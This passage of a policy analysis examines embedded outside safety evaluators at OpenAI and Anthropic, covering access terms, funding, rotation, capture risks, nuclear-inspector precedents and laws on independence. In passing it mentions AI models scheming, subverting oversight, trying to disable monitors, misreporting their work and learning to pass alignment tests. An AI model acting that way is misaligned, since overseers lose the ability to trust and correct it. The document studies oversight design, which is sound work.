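Several critics accused OpenAI of going back on Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, called "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already committed publicly, and says nobody had a good answer. Both men are in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, but their description of the access matches the published terms.

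Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four assessments covers what he considers an evaluator's main job, checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

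The critics are right that the November terms fall short of the September pledge. Transluce, which has reason to be polite about its host, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. In its reply, OpenAI explains why the access is limited but doesn't claim that it is employee-like. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which is much vaguer than Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge.

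The pilots may still be useful, and OpenAI may still intend to keep the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access to models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution. California sued the company the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and the state's lawyers could use whatever the assessors publish.

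### The two companies compared

METR's agreement is the most generous that Anthropic has announced. The terms at OpenAI vary from one assessor to another.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use | Selected models, data and documents for each task; no internal Slack |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to approved staff and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
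| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |
| Use of what staff say | Anthropic encourages sharing, but model architecture, customer data and privileged material are off limits | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence to publish it |
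| Money | METR takes no funding from AI companies | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because evaluators are embedded partly to examine those models. Transluce could find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI's staff use every day and be unable to tell the public. It would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The public would have to rely on the committee's members to act on the problem.

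The table would look different if it compared Faculty at Anthropic with Apollo at OpenAI. Anthropic says its agreements with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Apollo has the right to publish two reports, which OpenAI can't redact merely because a finding is unfavourable. That right may be stronger than any Faculty gets.

### Shared offices

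The terms that make Anthropic's arrangement more useful also increase the risk of socialisation. METR's staff share offices with people who worry about the same risks, and can ask them questions all day. Anthropic wants its employees to treat METR's staff much like colleagues. Kwak expects overseers to adopt an industry's outlook under similar conditions. METR's team may also already have a good deal in common with Anthropic's safety staff.

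At OpenAI, Transluce's staff will have six weeks and a temporary workspace, which leaves little time for friendships to affect their judgement. Apollo's team will stay longer but can't move freely among the staff. OpenAI probably chose these limits to protect its secrets, but they also reduce the social pressure on assessors. Because of the same limits, though, assessors may never learn what they need to ask about.

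It is unclear how quickly sharing an office would affect evaluators. The American studies of audit partners found no clear decline in audit quality over five years, which is some reason not to expect METR's team to become noticeably more lenient in one year. But embedded evaluators may spend far more time with the host's staff than an audit partner does, and AI evaluation depends more on personal judgement than auditing does.

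Colleagues at METR could notice if the team's standards slipped, but confidentiality may make this harder. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit who inside METR knows what. The policy covers METR's funding and relationships with developers as well as non-public access to models. Such rules help persuade a developer to open its systems. But under them, an embedded evaluator who is unsure about an incident may find it easier to discuss it with Anthropic's staff, who already know the details, than with most of METR.

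### Dependence on the next invitation

Short agreements reduce the time for socialisation, but they make evaluators think sooner about whether the developer will invite them back. Transluce's six weeks will end around the middle of January, and its follow-up is supposed to begin soon afterwards on terms that aren't final. Transluce may well be negotiating broader access while it writes its first report. An evaluator with a secure two-year agreement could publish an unwelcome finding in the third month and still have most of its work ahead.

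Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

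The two groups stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, changes in tone and emphasis affect how seriously readers take a finding, and outsiders can't judge those changes without seeing the earlier drafts.

The investigators were on site for only six days, so friendship with OpenAI's staff is an unlikely explanation for this pressure. They could also describe what had influenced them, which makes an unconscious change of view less likely. They apparently wanted to protect future investigations, including those by other evaluators.

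### Former colleagues and joint projects

The evaluators and the developers hire from the same small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, one of Apollo's founding members, about six weeks before its agreement with Apollo. The dismissal could make Apollo's team suspicious of OpenAI or anxious not to provoke it, so the existence of such a tie isn't enough to predict how it will affect evaluators.

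Joint research may create a more specific conflict of interest. Apollo helped OpenAI stress-test training methods intended to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert oversight. If OpenAI used methods that Apollo had tested, Apollo would partly be judging whether its own earlier work had missed something. An evaluator that hadn't worked with OpenAI on those methods would avoid the conflict but need longer to understand them. Apollo could reduce the problem by giving that part of the assessment to people who hadn't worked on the earlier project.

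### Sacks's criticism and METR's money

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence, pointing to its links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. According to The Straits Times, METR responded that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Anthropic said in September that METR would fund any embedded work itself.

METR's policy only partly addresses Sacks's objection. It removes the most obvious financial pressure, since Anthropic can't cut METR's budget after a critical report. But it doesn't necessarily exclude money from Anthropic investors who aren't executives, and because it covers only funding, it doesn't address the social ties that METR has disclosed.

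An evaluator can have ties to a developer without taking its money, as METR's history shows. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received about $1.5 million in 2022 through grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These grants came before METR became a separate organisation and don't show that it favoured Anthropic, but a rule about company money would not cover ties of this kind.

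METR has also received non-cash support. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and computing credits for evaluation research. METR had no formal agreements with them at the time and said it wanted some. Computing credits don't pay salaries, but an organisation that can't easily afford the computing itself may still come to depend on them.

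Sacks could be right about METR's ties even though he has often criticised Anthropic and has his own interests in the technology industry. The ties matter more now that METR works inside both companies. If its staff have more friends at Anthropic than at OpenAI, they could judge OpenAI fairly and still give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Comparing METR's reports on the two companies might reveal this, but the comparison would need care because METR has broader access at Anthropic and will be studying different models at each.

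### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR's published work gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic had won it over before the embedding began. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

The section relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. It also said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and that the section's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

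By then METR and Anthropic had worked together several times. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the review covered both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. In March, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Despite this contact, METR published a critical review two months later.

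Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is evidence against the fear that a developer will shut out anyone who criticises it, at least when the criticism concerns the quality of an argument. A finding that Anthropic should delay a valuable model would be a harder test of its tolerance. Anthropic also gains credibility from an evaluator with a record of disagreeing with it, so it has a selfish reason to tolerate some criticism.

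The May review also had limits, which readers know about only because METR disclosed them. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

One critical review can't show whether METR was becoming stricter or more lenient, since the quality of Anthropic's reports may have changed too. But outsiders can compare it with METR's reports from inside the company. If METR finds similar evidence sufficient in a later version of the same section, it should be able to explain why it changed its mind.

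## Ways to build liaison and evaluator roles that resist drift

Outsiders can look for drift by comparing METR's critical review of Anthropic with its later reports, but by the time they found it, officials might have relied on lenient findings for a year or more. It would be better to design these jobs so that an evaluator's judgement is less likely to shift, or so that a shift does less harm. Many of the usual safeguards instead address who gets the job, who pays for it and who can silence the evaluator, which are separate problems that may matter just as much.

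| Measure | What it mainly addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body appoints evaluators | Selection | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, untested alone | Evaluators may lack the right expertise |
| A common fund pays them | Bargains and self-serving judgement | Strong as part of the same package; factory audits point the same way | Someone has to raise the money and run the fund |
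| Rotation | Socialisation | Mixed | Lost knowledge |
| A second team rechecks a sample | Bargains, and any leniency the second team doesn't share | Strong for physical measurements, thin for matters of judgement | Two teams need access |
| Evaluators keep a home team outside the developer | Socialisation | Indirect, from surveys of auditors | More people learn the developer's secrets |
| Waiting periods and bans on shareholdings | Career hopes and self-serving judgement | Good on the problem, weak on the remedy | Fewer people take the job |
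| Rights to publish and to dispute redactions | Lack of power | Weak, mostly single cases | Leaks, and arguments over wording |
| A public-interest group takes part | Bargains and socialisation | Mostly theory | Slower work, and one more party with its own interests |

The evidence is strongest for appointment, pay and backchecks, but these may not matter most. The evidence may be stronger partly because researchers can randomise an auditor's fee much more easily than an auditor's personal relationships.

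### Appointment and pay

An outside body that appointed AI evaluators would have to let developers object to some candidates, for instance on security grounds. It could require a written reason for each objection and publish the number of objections. If a developer turned down five of eight candidates, people outside would then know, which they would not at present, and could expect it to explain why.

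Funding is harder to settle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" So far the answer varies. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but it has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research charges developers market rates, but it doesn't accept fees that depend on the results, and it doesn't take grants or investments from the developers it evaluates.

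METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. It relies instead on donors, who gave it $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Few evaluators could raise that much, though, and donors who worry about AI may prefer certain findings.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays its auditor. For comparison, Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and decide who qualifies as an assessor. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, bring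 the founding members together and provide the initial money.

A fund like this would stop a developer from punishing its own assessor by withholding a fee. But all the money would still come from developers, so assessors might avoid methods that the whole industry dislikes. A developer could also leave a voluntary fund after a bad report, which a compulsory levy would prevent. Grants that last several years would help with both problems. The AI Evaluator Forum letter similarly calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering finding.

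### A second team and a home team

Backchecks can catch sincere leniency as well as fraud. If an evaluator has become lenient, a second person who reads the same transcripts will probably grade some of them more harshly, whatever caused the leniency, provided the second person hasn't changed in the same way. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which two people have to approve a decision, but two people who have shared an office at the developer for a year may agree because both have become lenient.

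Anthropic's terms make it hard for METR to provide an independent second reader. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six embedded evaluators are doing, according to Clubic.

Anthropic could get round this by clearing two more METR employees who would never work in its offices. They could regrade a random tenth of the transcripts and talk to the embedded team every week about its hardest cases. They would also remind the six how people at METR usually judge such cases, which the research on auditors' professional identification suggests may help. The drawback is that two more people could leak something.

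### Careers and shares

The patent studies are good evidence that job prospects can bias judgement. They don't show that waiting periods fix it, and examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them. The evaluator's employer could make a waiting period less off-putting by paying a salary during it. If six months' salary cost $150,000 each and four people left each year, the total would be $600,000 a year, which METR could afford but a small group could not.

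Restrictions on people who come from developers could do more damage, because a rule that kept recent developer employees out of evaluation would exclude some of the people who know best where to look for problems. Infobae reports that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Shares are easier to regulate because someone either owns them or doesn't. According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer often can't sell their shares for some time, which can make a ban hard to follow. Apollo Research deals with this by recusing anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

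That rule leaves a gap if it covers only the organisation under evaluation. Someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI, and might gain if OpenAI had to delay a model. She would be biased towards harsh findings, which would misinform readers just as badly as capture, though nobody would call it that. A better rule would also cover stakes in competing developers, and would let people who can't yet sell their shares work on test methods until they can.

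### Publication

Publication rights mostly help an evaluator who already has something unwelcome to report, and they give outsiders a series of reports to compare, but they don't make an evaluator stricter.

The AI Evaluator Forum signatories want a time limit on the redaction process, so that a developer can't delay a report indefinitely by arguing over redactions. They also want evaluators to be free to explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. Those explanations could help readers detect drift. If, for example, METR's evaluators disagreed with Anthropic's staff about 12 incidents in the first report and two in the third, readers would at least know to ask why. The evaluators might have drifted, but they might also have learned something, or Anthropic's staff might have become stricter.

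OpenAI's September 2026 guidance for outside assessors would give developers time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible if the report describes a way past a model's safeguards, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the finding is that staff ignored a safety rule. In either case, the report should give the date the evaluator told the company, so that a quick repair doesn't hide the original problem.

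### A third party in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to bring in a public-interest group is appealing in theory because a developer would have to win over two overseers with different interests. But there is little direct evidence that it works, and it would be awkward at an AI developer. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR by default, though it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic would probably be much less willing to share it with a consumer group.

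The group wouldn't need to see everything, however. It could approve the grading rules before testing starts, receive the list of planned tests and later check which ones the evaluators had dropped. If a few members signed confidentiality agreements, they could also sit in on disputes about redactions. These steps would expose some lenient choices without revealing how the model works.

The letter's signatories also ask for prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board. This would help an evaluator report a finding that a manager wants to suppress, but the board has a duty to the company and isn't a substitute for the public.

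### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines several of these measures. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they see the same managers and control-room staff every working day. Like bank examiners, they are government employees, so the plant doesn't choose or pay them.

The NRC has traditionally limited a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. It does not limit total time in the job or the number of plants, according to *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of its inspection manual revised in March 2025. An inspector can therefore spend a whole career as a resident. The seven-year limit guards against inspectors becoming attached to one plant's staff but not against their gradually adopting the nuclear industry's outlook.

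Federal ethics rules also bar many NRC employees, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in companies on a list the agency maintains.

Resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Even in a week, an inspector who has stopped noticing a leaking valve at her own plant may notice that the other plant repairs its valves. This seems less disruptive than rotation, because nobody has to move house and the home plant keeps an inspector who knows it.

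Supervisors from outside the plant do most of the monitoring of resident inspectors. They talk to their inspectors several times a week, and are supposed to watch each one at work at least once a year if practicable. They consider, among other things, whether the inspector checks the plant's information independently, whether the facts support her findings, and how plant staff respond to her questions. They have to assess her objectivity in her annual performance review, and act if a pattern suggests she is becoming less objective.

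The NRC defines objectivity as freedom "from both partiality and antagonism" towards the plant. Most discussion of capture ignores antagonism. An inspector who has fallen out with a plant manager may exaggerate minor faults, and a supervisor who looked only for leniency would miss the exaggeration.

These visits fall short of a backcheck because the inspector knows her supervisor is watching and can be more careful that day. Having a second inspector repeat part of last month's inspection without warning would be more informative, though conditions at the plant might have changed. An AI evaluator's work is easier to check this way because a saved transcript doesn't change.

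Supervisors also ask plant managers whether they have had significant conflicts with inspectors. This can expose rudeness or mistakes, but strict inspectors will probably attract more complaints than lenient ones. It helps that senior NRC officials must check that a complaint is valid before acting on it. If METR asked Anthropic for feedback on its six evaluators, it would also need to avoid treating a lack of complaints as a sign of good work.

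Another NRC rule would work badly in AI. It bars inspectors from tracking or charting minor issues, which probably keeps their attention on serious risks and stops them from building a case out of trivia. In AI, a growing number of small oddities may be the first sign of a serious problem. If an evaluator notices that a model made slightly misleading statements about its work in 3 of every 1,000 tasks in March and 9 of every 1,000 in June, they should chart the increase.

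Incoming resident inspectors typically overlap with the person they replace for about three months, and a regional administrator has to approve any overlap longer than six months (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how outgoing inspectors hand over their duties, so that newcomers know the site well enough to inspect it and respond to an emergency.

An agency with posts to fill can match people to them poorly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a survey in which 19% of respondents did not feel that the NRC took proper account of expertise and technical background when it assigned residents. The article, written by a former instructor at the NRC's training centre, also describes two students there. One had spent 30 years working with one of the two main American reactor types and was learning about the other.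 The second did well in the course on one type, and the NRC promptly sent him to a plant with the other. These are two anecdotes, but AI evaluators would face the same problem if a rotation scheme moved a specialist in biological risks to a post that needed someone who understood training code.

The NRC also tracks how well it recruits and keeps resident inspectors, as its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) describes. An evaluation group with strict rules on rotation and shareholdings should do the same, because a rule that drives away good inspectors could do more harm than the leniency it prevents.

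The NRC's arrangements are best seen as options an evaluation group could try, several of which cost very little. None of this proves that the agency's residents stay strict.

### Six evaluators, a third of them replaced every six months

Suppose a developer hosts six evaluators and their employer replaces two of them every six months. Each evaluator stays for 18 months, and the six have been there for nine months on average.

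Just before a change, two team members have worked with this developer for 18 months, two for 12 and two for six, a total of 72 person-months. The two who leave account for 36 of those, so replacing a third of the team removes half of its experience with the developer.

The effect on the team's work depends on how quickly newcomers learn. If a newcomer notices nothing useful on the first day and improves steadily until she is fully effective after six months, the two newest members together do the work of one person on average, and the team of six does the work of five. An overlap of three months, as at the NRC, would help the newcomers but put eight people on the team for half of the time, which costs as much as one extra full-time evaluator.

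Replacing all six together every 18 months would give the same average output as staggered replacement, but the new team would start with no knowledge of the systems and nobody to ask. Staggered replacement leaves four people who can explain the systems to newcomers. Those four can also tell newcomers which findings aren't worth the trouble, as colleagues at the New York Fed may have done.

If the employer instead replaces two people a year, stays lengthen to three years and the team does the work of five and a half people. The longer stay is better if evaluators don't drift and worse if they drift a lot. On the bell curve of incident severity used earlier, a new evaluator reports 15.9% of the incidents she sees. If her threshold then rises steadily, the two schedules produce the same number of reports when the rise is about 0.08 a year. At that rate she would report 10.7% of incidents by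 the end of her third year, about a third fewer than when she arrived.

If newcomers take six months to learn the job, drift would therefore have to be fairly severe to justify replacing people that often. Faster learning would favour shorter stays. The American audit studies found no clear decline even over five years, so annual replacement seems a more sensible starting point for AI evaluators. Having evaluators regrade the same transcripts each year would show whether their standards were slipping faster than those studies suggest.

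The shortage of specialists strengthens the case for longer stays. If five developers each hosted six evaluators, 20 people a year would leave those 30 posts under the six-month schedule, and ten under the annual one. If nobody could ever evaluate a second developer, the field would have to replace everyone who left with a new specialist.

Moving people between developers would avoid most of this, but developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. A year's gap between postings would ease that worry, because many technical secrets lose value quickly. With one-year gaps, keeping 30 posts filled would take 50 people if each stay lasted 18 months, or 40 if it lasted three years.

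People between postings could form the home team, regrade transcripts and train newcomers. They would know the developer's systems well, but some might have adopted its outlook, so people who had never worked there should do part of the regrading.

### Designs from evaluators and developers

In September 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research both set out ways to organise assessments around safety claims. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines several claims and must state its assumptions and the remaining risks. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims.

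Having evaluators test specific claims should limit the damage from drift. A friendly evaluator can easily be generous when the claim is "Our monitoring is adequate." She has much less room to be generous when it is "Our monitor flagged at least 95% of 200 planted attempts to disable it," and a second team can repeat the test. The weakness is that developers write the claims. A company could offer only narrow claims that it knows it can defend, and the evaluators could confirm them all without looking at its biggest problem.

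Besides individual claims, OpenAI's guidance covers critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and investigations of serious incidents of misaligned behaviour, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The guidance also names assessors' competence and independence as a principle. When outsiders assess safety cases, OpenAI wants them to ask whether its staff followed the conditions those staff had set. That is close to the check on the company's own commitments that Mowshowitz found missing from all four of its November agreements.

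METR's October proposal starts from possible harms instead of the developer's claims. METR wants to survey a developer's systems broadly for misaligned behaviour and estimate the worst plausible outcomes. Mother Jones reports that METR's researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions. To investigate an incident, METR would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide.

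A broad survey is more likely to find a problem that nobody at the company thought to make a claim about. But it depends more on the evaluators' judgement about what to pursue and needs much more contact with staff, so the evaluators have more opportunity to drift. A developer could reasonably host one team of each kind. The claims team's results would be easy to recheck, and the survey team could suggest claims that the developer had avoided making.

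Neither design works well if the science is too immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and points out that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations about behaviour outside the specific test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Cotra argues that companies should make the evidence about risk public, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

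If they are right, evaluations will depend heavily on evaluators' personal judgement for some years, and a change in that judgement will matter more than it would in a field with settled measurements. Publishing more evidence would let outsiders use the facts to challenge an evaluator's conclusions. It can't replace the evaluator entirely, because some of the evidence would help attackers.

Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a national board oversee AI auditors, much as a regulator inspects American audit firms. The board could accredit evaluators, investigate complaints and order backchecks at several developers using the same grading rules. It would be particularly good at noticing an evaluator who had become more lenient than the rest of the field, but it would miss drift shared by the whole field. It would also have to hire from the same small group of specialists. In the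 meantime, METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation terms, according to the AI Evaluator Forum.

### What laws and accords require on independence

Europe has the most detailed rules already in force. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

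The second exception is understandable given the shortage, but it lets the developer judge whether anyone is good enough to examine it. The developer also chooses the evaluator, and the code sets no limit on how long the two may work together.

In California, the original version of SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would have considered each body's independence from the AI industry. But developers would have chosen among the licensed bodies, and one known for granting certificates easily could have attracted plenty of customers, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Another 2025 bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. Such reports can expose an auditor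 who lies, but few outsiders would know enough to report one who had grown too trusting.

The White House Accord of September 2026 requires far less. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord did not specify how evaluators would be funded, what access they would have or to whom they would report, according to CNBC. A developer could probably comply by using an evaluator that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would reject for having other business with that developer.

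Two bills in Congress would go further. The VET AI Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would have the federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Clear guidelines could settle what "independent" means, but developers could ignore them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme that developers would have to take part in to deploy advanced models.

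Compulsory testing would remove testers' fear of losing access, which none of the voluntary arrangements can do. Government testers would also come under federal conflict-of-interest law. The department would still have to decide how long testers stay with one developer and who rechecks their work. It would also have to persuade testers to turn down the developers' salaries long enough to become good at the job.
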